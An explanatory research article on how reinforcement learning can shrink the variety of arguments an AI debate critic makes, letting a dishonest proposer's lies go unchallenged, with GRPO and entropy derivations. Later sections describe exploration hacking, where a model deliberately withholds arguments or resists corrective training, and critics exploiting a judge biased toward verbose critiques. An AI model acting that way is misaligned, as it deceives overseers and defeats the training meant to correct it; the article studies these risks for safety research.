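# Entropy collapse and shrinking argument diversity in the reinforcement learning of AI debaters

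## How debate training works, and what entropy and variety of argument mean

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI models on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict determines each model's reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, hoping that models would learn to be honest because an equally able opponent would expose their lies. Debate training uses reinforcement learning, in which each output earns a numerical reward and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely.

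Reinforcement learning also tends to concentrate a model on a few outputs. In severe cases, which researchers call entropy collapse, the model nearly stops trying alternatives. A debater in that state might repeat the same few objections and never try the one that would expose a particular lie. But a model can lose variety of phrasing or variety of argument without losing the other, and only a loss of arguments would cause this failure.

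### One round of debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters on competition mathematics at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the reward.) They print a round that shows the whole cycle. The question gives three positive numbers x, y and z for which

(x/y + y/z + z/x) + (y/x + z/y + x/z) = 8

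and asks for the smallest possible product of the two bracketed sums.

The proposer, the debater that gives and defends an answer, called the first sum E, making the product E(8 − E). It observed that x/y, y/z and z/x are the three roots of a cubic equation. A cubic with three distinct real roots has turning points, and this one has them only if E is above roughly 3.62. The proposer took 3.62 as the smallest possible value of E and answered (11√105 − 81)/2, about 15.86. This was wrong because a cubic can have turning points and still have only one real root. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, about 15.97.

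The critic had at most 100 words to find faults in the answer. It objected that at the proposer's value of E the cubic has one real root instead of three, so no x, y and z produce that value. This is a refutation, meaning an argument that shows the judge that a particular answer is false. The judge, a smaller model than the debaters, worked through the algebra and ruled for the critic.

Kenton and colleagues sample the judge eight times per debate to set the rewards. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets 1 − r, apart from penalties for bad formatting and overlong critiques. If seven of the eight votes in the round above went to the critic, the proposer would get 0.125 and the critic 0.875.

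A single model then learns both roles, proposer and critic, under different prompts. This is a form of self-play, in which a model trains against itself or against a copy that is also learning. For each question, the training code randomly picks which turn to train, the critique or the solution. If it picks the critique, the model writes one solution and several independent critiques of it, the judge votes on each critique, and the update uses only the critiques. If it picks the solution, the model writes several solutions, and each receives one critique and a verdict. About half of each batch therefore trains the proposer and half the critic, while the judge stays frozen throughout.

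### The honesty argument and the play it assumes

Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a false answer loses to an opponent who names its flaw, a false criticism loses to a good rebuttal, and the best policy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday, in which one debater recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first says the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this one line of argument to a point simple enough to decide, without weighing every other consideration, but has to trust that the debaters picked the line that mattered.

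They also give a formal version, in which J(q, x, y) = 1 means that the judge sides with the proposer after seeing question q, answer x and critique y. An answer x is safe for the proposer only if J = 1 for every possible critique y, so a single refutation is enough to defeat it. By the same reasoning, with more turns, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in turn-limited Go.

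All of this assumes optimal play, in which the critic searches every possible critique and finds a refutation whenever one exists. A trained critic tries only the critiques it has some real chance of writing. If the refutation is not among them, the false answer wins and training reinforces it.

The method's inventors acknowledged that no practical system reaches optimal play and that they knew of no theory showing that self-play stably converges to it. They sketched a possible cycle in which both agents become honest and forget how to point out lies because they no longer practice, until one starts lying again and beats the other. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), also concedes that nothing guarantees optimal play or correct statements.

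The gap was still open seven years later, when Buhl, Pfau and colleagues published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that debate had made a system safe. One requirement is an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the debaters are not missing out on high reward from strategies they have not tried. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say they do not know how to get this evidence. Their main worry is exploration hacking, where a model avoids certain arguments so that training will not reinforce them. Entropy collapse would break the same requirement even if the model were not trying to influence its training.

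Obfuscated arguments are another obstacle, easy to confuse with entropy collapse. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate with any feasible amount of computation, so more variety in the critic's attempts would help little. In entropy collapse, the critic stops producing refutations that are within its ability.

### Sampling, advantage and GRPO

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. These probabilities make up the model's policy, and drawing tokens according to them is called sampling. Because sampling involves chance, the model can write eight different critiques from the same prompt.

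The training algorithm needs to know which of the eight to encourage. It uses the advantage, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as how much better an action is than the average in the same situation. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, estimates this in a simple way. It samples a group of outputs for one prompt and compares them with each other:

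advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight critiques of the flawed solution above name the unattainable value of E and receive a reward of 0.875 each, while the other six criticize the presentation and receive 0.125 each. The mean reward is 0.3125 and the standard deviation is about 0.325, so the two good critiques get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Every token gets the advantage of its critique, so the update makes the tokens in the good critiques more likely in their contexts and those in the others less likely.

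Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm, so this arithmetic illustrates the type of update and may not match theirs. With any method that compares samples within a group, if all eight critiques earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from the group. An argument that appears in none of the eight also gets no advantage, however good it is. A refutation that the critic would write once in a thousand attempts appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

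### Entropy and pass@k

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a critic that can open with any of four objections. If all four are equally likely, H = ln 4, about 1.39 nats. If one has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, H falls to about 0.17. Raising e to the power H turns this into an effective number of options: 4 in the even case and about 1.2 in the lopsided one, although all four objections remain possible in both.

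Training logs usually include token entropy, which is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in a text and then over many texts. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as comparison with a reference answer, replaces the judge.) The model's token entropy started at about 0.25 nats per token, dropped sharply within 50 steps and eventually fell to nearly zero, because updates that sharpen the distribution outweighed those that spread it.

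A different statistic, pass@k, captures what variety is worth when a model gets several tries. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out the standard way to estimate it. Draw n samples, at least as many as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

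where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct answers in 10 samples, pass@5 comes to 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The shortcut of treating the observed success rate as exact gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

They also found that the best sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities, depends on k. One of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with a single try and at 0.8 with a hundred, since more varied attempts are more likely to include one that works. Training can therefore raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. A model that solves every problem 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.30 and a pass@10 of 0.97. One that always solves the same half of the problems and never the other half scores 0.50 on both. For a critic, a "correct" answer would be one that names the real flaw,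 so the second model corresponds to a critic that never finds the flaw in half of the cases, however many times it tries.

### Wording and strategy

Token entropy and pass@k both leave open what kind of variety a model has. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate the kinds with an identity from information theory. Sort every text a model might write into strategies, so that each text belongs to exactly one. Then

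H(text) = H(strategy) + H(text given strategy)

The last term is the entropy of the wording once the strategy is fixed, averaged over strategies. Because the text determines the strategy, the entropy of the two together equals the entropy of the text alone. It also equals the entropy of the strategy plus the entropy left in the text once the strategy is known, which gives the identity. Yu and colleagues apply it to correct solutions of mathematics problems, but the proof doesn't depend on the kind of text, so the identity also holds for critiques.

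Consider some critics answering the same solution:

| Critic | H(strategy) | H(text given strategy) | H(text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strategy, 1,000 equally likely phrasings | 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Eight equally likely strategies, one phrasing each | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Eight equally likely strategies, 1,000 phrasings each | 2.1 | 6.9 | 9.0 |

The critic in the top row has more than three times the entropy of the one below it but no strategy diversity. It words a single objection in a thousand ways, and a false answer that survives one version will probably survive them all. The critic in the middle row varies its wording very little, but it can make eight different kinds of objection. The H(strategy) column measures the strategy diversity that matters for debate, which is how many kinds of argument a model uses and how evenly it uses them, regardless of wording.

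Token entropy is a poor guide to that column because the choice of strategy can account for very little of it. For texts of a fixed length, the entropy of the whole text equals the average token entropy times the number of tokens. A 200-token critique at 0.25 nats per token therefore has 50 nats of entropy, of which a choice among eight equally likely strategies accounts for only 2.1. If training removed seven of the eight strategies but left the variety of wording unchanged, the logged average would fall from 0.25 to 0.24, too small a change to notice on the training curve.

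Token entropy can also be low while a model's strategies stay diverse. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares token entropy with the entropy of phrases that mark a strategic move, and argues that a model can be very predictable from one token to the next while its plans stay diverse. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of one model with six algorithms and sorted the correct solutions by core strategy. One algorithm drove token entropy close to zero early in training, yet the two models trained with it kept 84% and 86% of their original effective number of strategies. Those were the largest losses in the study, so low entropy and lost strategies were still loosely associated.

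These percentages can be high even when a model has lost all its variety, because the effective number of strategies cannot fall below one. A model that started with 1.2 strategies per problem and ended with one would still have kept 83%. A high percentage is therefore reassuring only if the starting number was well above one. Yu and colleagues also ran each algorithm with only one random seed.

### Estimating strategy diversity

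Researchers can't read H(strategy) directly from a model, because the policy gives probabilities for tokens, not arguments. They estimate variety from samples instead, and the estimates that need the least computation count overlapping strings of words. These counts mostly measure token entropy again. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the diversity of five-word strings across a model's answers had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the model's entropy over training.

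Text embeddings can be used to measure how much outputs differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings near each other, and the diversity score is the average distance between sampled outputs. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses this measure and finds that diversity rises with entropy per token, and that fine-tuning nearly triples how steeply it rises. Because this relationship differs from model to model, the size of a drop in one can't be inferred from a drop in the other alone.

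Embeddings can misjudge how much two critiques differ. Objections to different steps of the same algebra share most of their vocabulary, while calm and indignant versions of one objection may be further apart. Average distance also doesn't show how many strategies there are. Two equally common strategies 0.7 apart give an average of 0.35, and so do eight equally common strategies that are all 0.4 apart.

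Sorting the samples into a fixed taxonomy gives a count. *DyJR* (2026) does this for a task in which a model translates questions into database queries, with five families of reasoning and 32 samples per question. The study builds the families in advance and gives each an identifying prefix, which makes the sorting easy. Critiques have no such labels, so a person or another model has to sort them, and mistakes can make the critiques look more varied than they are. If a critic has one strategy and the sorter misfiles 10% of its critiques at random among seven other categories, the measured entropy is 0.52 nats, an effective 1.7 strategies instead of one. Yu and colleagues give the correction, which is to subtract the sorter's uncertainty about each text, but that requires knowing how often the sorter errs.

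The choice of categories matters as much as the accuracy. A taxonomy with a single category for "calculation error" hides any loss of variety within that category, and it has no place for arguments its designers did not foresee. Sorting by strict equivalence of meaning instead counts too many strategies. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed et al., 2025) describes a common version that groups two texts only if each implies the other. Two critiques that use the same approach on different lines of a proof would fail that test and count as separate strategies. Pooling across questions also inflates the count, because a critic with one stock objection for geometry and another for probability looks varied over a whole test set even though it raises only one objection on any given question.

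Small samples bias the estimate downwards. McCabe and colleagues calculate that when a few categories are common and the rest increasingly rare, ten samples will on average miss at least one category if there are more than four. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) makes the same point about distributions in which most categories are rare. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and their method partly corrects for it. If k categories appear in n samples and f of them appear exactly once, the estimate of the true number is kn/(n − f). For example, if ten critiques show four strategies, two of which appear only once, the estimate is five strategies.

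This bias is a problem for studying debate because the rare arguments are the ones at issue. It also does not cancel out when researchers compare a model before and after training. The sample usually misses more categories from the earlier, more varied model, so the comparison tends to understate the loss of variety.

A more direct test, which doesn't require classifying arguments, is to plant known errors in solutions, sample many critiques of each solution, and record the share of errors that at least one critique identifies. This measure is pass@k applied to critics. Kenton and colleagues wrote a prompt that could produce the flawed solutions, though they used it to study whether debate overcomes an instruction to deceive. The prompt instructs the proposer to hide one subtle mistake that changes the final answer, and suggests a sign error, an off-by-one mistake, a faulty case analysis,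 a bad algebraic step or a misapplied identity.

The share of errors found comes closest to measuring what the honesty argument depends on, but it can mislead. It mixes variety with skill, because a critic that simply re-solves each problem may find nearly every planted error with one strategy, while a critic with many strategies and weak algebra finds few. A single overall share can also hide which types of error a critic misses. A critic that catches every sign error and no faulty case analysis scores 50% on an even mix of the two, and so does a critic that catches half of each, but only the first lets a proposer make one type of error without ever being penalized. The results therefore have to be broken down by type of error, and they still cover only the types that someone thought to plant, whereas a proposer under training will settle on whatever errors its critic misses.

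## How a critic with few arguments could leave lies unchallenged

Training could cause a critic to miss a type of error that it once caught, even if the reward never favours ignoring that error. The argument for this depends on how lies differ, what reinforcement learning does to rare successes, and how a proposer benefits from errors the critic has stopped looking for. Most measurements of these individual steps come from mathematics training without debates, so the argument as a whole is a prediction about debate.

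### From a favourite objection to an unchallenged lie

False answers can be grouped into families whose members share a kind of flaw and can be refuted by the same kind of argument. In one family of wrong answers to competition problems, the proposer makes an algebra mistake, and the critic can refute the answer by redoing the faulty line. In another, the algebra is correct but no permitted x, y and z can produce the proposed minimum, as in the round that Kenton and colleagues print. Redoing the algebra doesn't reveal this flaw, so the critic has to check whether the value is attainable.

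Suppose that slips are common early in training and unattainable minimums are rare. Most of the critic's wins then come from redoing algebra, so training makes that objection more likely. The same happens on answers that contain both flaws, where either objection would win. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, explain why with the average contribution of an output y to a simple policy-gradient update:

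advantage of y × probability of y × gradient of the log-probability of y

An objection that the critic makes a tenth as often contributes about a tenth as much, even when it persuades the judge equally well.

Sampling in small groups widens the gap. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the policy without containing a particular rare success. Let μ be the chance that a critique wins by any argument, and τ the chance that it wins by the rare one. For a group of N critiques, the answer is

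(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The first term covers all groups that lack the rare argument. The other two terms subtract groups in which every critique wins or every critique loses, since equal rewards cause no update. If μ is 0.5 and τ is 0.05, the result is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. So in about two thirds of groups of eight, training strengthens other winning arguments but not the rare one. Because probabilities sum to one, this can make the rare argument less likely. Plyusov and colleagues prove for a simplified policy that correct outputs outside the sample can become less likely even while correct outputs overall become more likely.

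They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with five group sizes. Average pass@256 was 70.5% before training. After training, it was 75.0% with groups of two, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32. Pass@1 was highest with groups of 32. The formula does not predict which group size will do worst in a real model. Groups of eight did worst here, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that researchers often choose 8 or 16 by convention.

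Up to this point, the rare argument has lost ground only where another argument also wins, which does no harm. The harm comes when the preference spills over to answers that only the rare argument can refute. All of a model's outputs depend on the same weights, so an update on one question also changes the probabilities on others. For a small update, Nguyen and colleagues approximate the change in the log-probability of another output as

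η × K × A

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of the output that the model trained on, and K measures how far the two outputs pull the weights in the same direction. If K is negative, rewarding one output makes the other less likely.

In one study, training a model on mathematics increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to problems outside the current batch. After about 300 steps, pass@256 fell below the original model's, while pass@1 kept rising. The model initially solved some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in words. Words worked better on the training problems, but code worked better on a test set called Minerva. Training replaced code with words even on Minerva, and performance dropped on the problems where code had worked. A debate critic could similarly learn to keep checking the algebra, and so miss a lie in an answer whose algebra is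 correct.

A critique that fails to refute a false answer gives the judge no reason to reject it, so the answer wins and the proposer becomes more likely to repeat it. True answers also win, so a missing refutation does not by itself reward lying more than honesty. The proposer moves towards the lie if the lie is easier to find than the truth, or more convincing to the judge. Suppose that four of eight solutions to a hard problem give an unattainable minimum, one gives the true minimum, and three contain errors that the critic catches. The five winners get equal advantages, so training reinforces the lie four times as often as the truth.

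### What groups of eight can find

Once the refutation is rare, the critic can recover it only by writing it by chance. If each critique contains it with probability p, a group of eight contains it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸, and 1,000 groups contain 8,000p examples of it on average. The table covers the case where every group responds to a lie that only this refutation would expose.

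| Probability per critique | Groups of eight that contain it | Expected successes in 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 400 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.00001 | 0.008% | 0.08 |

If the critic writes the refutation with probability 0.05, that argument wins in about a third of groups, which gives the critic many examples to learn from. At 0.00001, it would write the refutation once per 12,500 of these lies on average, and there is a 92% chance that 1,000 groups would not include it. The critic can still make the argument, and a few hundred thousand critiques would probably include it, but training does not sample that many for one kind of lie.

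A single success does not restore a refutation either. Many algorithms clip their updates, which limits how far one batch can move a probability. In a 2026 post on how reinforcement learning removes unwanted behaviour, Brown, Kirch and colleagues point out that clipping can therefore weaken the effect of a rare success. If each success raised the refutation's probability by 20%, raising it from 0.001 to 0.05 would take 22 successes, and raising it from 0.00001 to 0.05 would take 47. Each success makes the next one come sooner, so the 22 successes would take about 740 groups. The 47 successes would take about 75,000 groups, with more than half of the wait coming before the fifth success.

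Until the critic samples the true refutation, GRPO may also train it to repeat failed objections that won votes by chance. A judge that votes several times on each critique will often give a few votes at random, and GRPO magnifies these small differences when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight critiques, one that gets a single stray vote out of eight while the others get none has an advantage of 2.65. A true refutation that gets all eight votes while the others get none has exactly the same advantage.

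### The race between narrowing and new encounters

The proposer's shift towards the lie works in the critic's favour in one respect, because it gives the critic more opportunities to write the refutation. What matters is whether those opportunities grow faster than the refutation's probability falls. Here the 1,000 groups cover all of the proposer's answers, and only some of them contain the lie:

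| | Share of answers with the lie | Probability of the refutation | Expected successes in 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before narrowing | 1% | 0.05 | 4 |
| Moderate narrowing | 50% | 0.001 | 4 |
| Severe narrowing | 50% | 0.00001 | 0.04 |

With moderate narrowing, the lie becomes 50 times as common and the refutation 50 times as rare, so the critic has as many successes to learn from as before. With severe narrowing, it has a hundredth as many. The proposer gives the critic more chances to refute the lie by telling it more often, but a lie that starts in 1% of answers can become at most 100 times as common. The refutation's probability has no such limit and can fall by a factor of thousands.

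The outcome therefore depends heavily on when the proposer finds the gap. If the refutation still has a probability of 0.01, the critic soon produces it again and relearns it. If the proposer finds the gap much later, its lies may go unchallenged for the rest of training. This makes common families of lies fairly unlikely to escape challenge, because the critic sees many examples while it can still refute them. The risk is highest for families that are rare at the start and begin to earn the proposer reward late in training.

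Narrowing also slows by itself as the critic improves. If 99% of critiques of algebra slips win, 92% of groups of eight contain only winners, and these groups cause no update because their rewards are equal. A noisy judge weakens this effect by keeping the rewards slightly unequal.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which mathematics problems a model could solve within 256 attempts as training progressed. The model became able to solve a noticeable share of the problems it had initially failed, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Reinforcement learning can evidently find solutions that were initially very rare, so a low starting probability does not determine whether training will find a solution or lose it.

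### Fitting the objection to the lie

The argument is easiest to attack on its treatment of the critic's choice. A critic reads the answer before it objects, and the probabilities in the tables are conditional on that answer. A critic that redoes algebra in 95% of all debates could still question attainability almost every time it sees a suspicious minimum. Its arguments would look repetitive overall without leaving any family of lies unchallenged.

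Private reasoning strengthens this reply. Kenton and colleagues let both debaters reason privately before writing the text the judge sees, so a critic can test several objections and submit the one that works. If the critic considered ten objections per critique, each with an independent 0.001 chance of being the right one, the refutation would turn up in 7.7% of groups of eight critiques, compared with 0.8% if it considered only one. But reinforcement learning also trains the private reasoning, so it could narrow the range of objections the critic considers.

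The reply holds only if the critic notices what kind of flaw it faces and training on one kind leaves its response to others intact. The shift from code to words on Minerva is evidence against the second condition, because the model could read each problem and still came to use the method that suited other problems. But training on one kind of problem can also help with others. In debate training without deliberate underperformance, Brown and colleagues found that improvement on other subjects carried over almost perfectly to health questions. They measured whether the proposer answered correctly, a skill that many subjects share, so the result is weak evidence about whether a critic keeps a specialised refutation that it rarely needs.

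### Habits that cover many families

A critic might not need a separate refutation for each family. Checking every step, including whether the conclusion follows, would expose both the algebra slip and the unattainable minimum. If training made the critic rely mainly on this check, it would cover more lies even as its strategies became less diverse.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this idea. In its protocol, the proposer breaks a claim into sub-claims and states which are true. The critic either wins by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the sub-claims, or picks one sub-claim to debate further. The process repeats until a sub-claim is simple enough for the judge to decide.

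Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and the proposer says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so the proposer must be misrepresenting at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. A critic that picks at random among the supposed two thirds therefore has at least a (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four, chance of picking a misrepresented paper, even if it doesn't know what is wrong with any of them. If the proposer says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one misrepresented paper could change the result, and the critic wins by pointing this out.

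Li and colleagues use a number ρ, the fractional block sensitivity, to extend the calculation to other ways of combining sub-claims. It measures how easily errors in the sub-claims can overturn the conclusion, and it equals 4 in the example with two thirds. In a debate with d levels, a critic that follows the prescribed sampling rule has a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ of ending at a false sub-claim, whatever the proposer does. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this minimum is one in 64, so it could take 293 separate debates to catch the lie with 99% probability. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

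This is a strong reply to the idea that every family needs its own refutation, but it works only if the proposer can support true claims without making them too sensitive, the judge is right about the final sub-claims, and the critic chooses at random. If training made the critic favour the first sub-claim in each list, a proposer could put its lies further down. A separate program could make the random choice, so that entropy collapse would not affect that part of the strategy.

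The theorem does not apply to ordinary debate, where the critic can write any objection, or to the protocol's closest predecessor, described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In that predecessor, the critic has a winning strategy against every dishonest proposer, but Li and colleagues note that it can depend on the proposer's strategy in complicated ways. The critic may therefore have to find a new strategy whenever the proposer changes.

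### Pressure from an adapting proposer

Debate differs from ordinary mathematics training because the critic's opponent reacts. If the critic relies on one objection, the proposer moves to lies that survive it, and the critic starts losing. Brown and colleagues observe that the opposed rewards give each debater a reason to expose the other's flaws. GRPO also gives larger advantages to rarer wins. A critique that is the only winner among eight gets 2.65, while each of seven winners gets 0.38. If a losing critic rediscovered a refutation that worked, GRPO would therefore reinforce it strongly.

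An adapting proposer raises the critic's reward for discovering new refutations but doesn't change how the critic samples. The higher reward only helps if the refutation appears in the sample, so the critic must still have a realistic chance of writing it when the proposer shifts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes preserving rare useful outputs, sharpening reliable ones and discovering new ones, and argues that ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards only sharpens reliable ones.

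A proposer that continually rotated through families of lies could keep the critic's arguments varied by giving it regular practice at each refutation. If the proposer rotated slowly, the critic would have time to forget refutations, as in the cycle that Irving and colleagues sketched. The outcome depends on how fast both players adapt. Experiments with attackers trained against other models give the most direct evidence on whether adaptation preserves variety.

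### Arguments that deserve to disappear

A fall in strategy diversity is harmful only if the critic loses its one practical way to expose some type of lie. Early in training, a critic may invent errors, complain about style or misread the question, and good training should eliminate all of these behaviors even though this reduces diversity.

The loss is an improvement, though, only if the judge rewards good arguments over bad ones. In preliminary runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues found that critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards verbose critiques. Under such a judge, the surviving arguments may be the worst ones. More exploration would not solve that problem, because it would help the critic find more ways to exploit the judge.

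### Why a stuck game can look finished

If the critic has stopped using an argument that refutes certain lies, the reward curves can look the same as they would if the proposer had learned to be honest. An honest proposer might win a steady 90% of debates, because most of its answers are true and the critic finds little to expose. A proposer that has settled on lies the critic no longer refutes might win just as often and as steadily. An answer key would distinguish the two cases, but debate is meant for questions that don't have one.

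The critic in the stuck game could earn a much higher reward, but small changes to its policy barely help. Suppose half of the answers contain the lie, and the refutation would raise the critic's reward on those answers from 0.1 to 0.9. Using the refutation on all of them would add 0.4 to the critic's average reward. Doubling its probability from 0.00001 to 0.00002 would add only 0.000004, which is too small to detect above the noise of any training run.

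Two debaters are in a local equilibrium if neither can gain by making a small change to its own policy, and in a global equilibrium if neither can gain by making any change. Stable win rates suggest at most that training is near a local equilibrium. The safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues therefore makes a stronger first main claim, that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much from any other policy. To support this claim, a developer has to show that computationally feasible debaters can reach such an equilibrium, that training has converged to a local one, and that this local equilibrium is also approximately global. Rewards that level off and outputs that look reasonable support only the claim of convergence.

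Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence that training will avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. They cite a proof that efficient algorithms can find equilibria in a class of simpler games, where a program can list every situation and action, but debate between language models is not in that class. They call their focus on exploration hacking "mostly a hunch".

An exploration guarantee would fill this gap. One proposed way to get it is to freeze the proposer and train the critic further. If the proposer's reward drops substantially, the critic had been missing something. If the reward stays level, the result is harder to interpret, because a critic that initially writes the refutation with probability 0.00001 would still need 12,500 relevant groups on average to write it once. Starting from an earlier version of the critic, or from another model, would make the test more convincing.

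Buhl and colleagues also propose taking the best of many samples from a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration could bring. This can work even when the trained critic has collapsed. If the trusted model wrote the missing refutation once in 100 attempts, 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of including it. Other ideas include training a model to predict the returns to exploration and examining the debater's internals. Buhl and colleagues expect that a new method for examining internals will be necessary.

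Even a global equilibrium can be a bad outcome if the rules allow it. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes a "babbling" equilibrium of competitive debate, in which even an ideal judge learns nothing about the right answer from the arguments. The safety case therefore needs a separate proof that the debaters make few errors in every approximate global equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* offers something close to this for its own protocol. If conclusions don't depend on a few pieces of evidence and the debaters claim only what they know, a developer can tell whether training succeeded by comparing the proposer's expected reward with a known threshold. This is far more informative than a stable win rate, but it still assumes that training has reached equilibrium. If the critic has collapsed instead, a dishonest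 proposer could stay above the threshold.

### Accidental and deliberate avoidance

Exploration hacking and accidental narrowing can both leave a refutation too rare to sample. Only exploration hacking is deliberate; a critic that has narrowed by accident may never come up with the refutation.

Brown and colleagues describe five conditions for reinforcement learning to remove an unwanted behaviour. Training must present situations that elicit the behaviour, the model must occasionally depart from it, the departure must change the reward, the reward must change the policy, and that change must carry over to other cases. If any of these fails, the behaviour can persist, and they stress that this can happen without any strategy on the model's part. In accidental narrowing, the main failure is that the critic almost never departs from its usual objection. A model can also avoid such departures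 deliberately. Jang, Falck and colleagues (*Exploration Hacking*, 2026) and Brown and colleagues both found that models set up to hold back can resist or slow the training that should correct them.

Remedies for a critic that has lost a refutation by accident may not work on one that withholds it on purpose. Larger groups and higher entropy give a rare refutation more chances to appear, but a model that is avoiding it could vary everything else and still leave it out. Brown and colleagues warn that an exploration bonus could then reinforce the avoidance. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* identifies critics that withhold useful critiques as an important case, and recommends training them to point out flaws that humans have inserted or already know about. The same training should help with accidental loss, since human-written examples can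 teach a refutation that the critic would almost never sample. It is less certain to help with flaws that no human could have found.

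## Theory: why policy-gradient training lowers entropy

Training makes a refutation too rare to sample only if it shifts probability from a critic's rarer arguments to its common ones. GRPO and most related algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which move a model's weights in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. A short calculation shows which of their updates lower entropy and which raise it. The calculation is fairly reliable for a single small update against a fixed source of reward, but much less reliable for a long run against an opponent that is also learning.

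### When a small update lowers entropy

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

Here a is an action, z(a) is its logit, and the sum runs over all actions b. An action is usually a token, but the same algebra works if a whole critique counts as one action. Raising one action's logit increases its probability and reduces the probabilities of all other actions by the same percentage.

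Differentiating the entropy H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) with respect to one logit gives

∂H/∂z(a) = −π(a) × (ln π(a) + H)

Because H is the average of −ln π, the bracket equals the action's log-probability minus the average log-probability. It is positive for likely actions, those with π(a) > e^(−H), and negative for unlikely ones, those with π(a) < e^(−H). Raising the logit of a likely action therefore lowers entropy, and raising the logit of an unlikely one increases it. The same threshold appears in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026).

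When a small update changes many logits at once, these effects add up:

ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) × (ln π(a) + H) × Δz(a) = −Cov(ln π(a), Δz(a))

The covariance is positive when the logits that rise belong mostly to actions that were already likely.

It remains to find which logits training raises. The expected reward is J = Σ π(a) r(a), where r(a) is the average reward for action a. Its derivative with respect to z(a) is π(a) × (r(a) − J), and r(a) − J is the advantage A(a). With learning rate η, one gradient step changes each logit by

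Δz(a) = η × π(a) × A(a)

Substituting this into the previous line gives

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(ln π(a), π(a) A(a))

Entropy falls when high-probability outputs tend to earn above-average rewards, and rises when rare outputs do better than common ones. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state this result as a theorem in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, building on an earlier derivation by Liu.

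*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) works out how an update on one sampled token affects entropy. Rewarding a likely token or penalizing an unlikely one usually lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token or penalizing a likely one usually raises it.

The covariance is usually positive because a pretrained model already tends to give good answers more probability than bad ones. Cui and colleagues found that it is larger on easier problems, where the model's most likely answer is more often correct. Similarly, if a critic's usual objection is common because it is often correct, training on ordinary mistakes should make it even more common.

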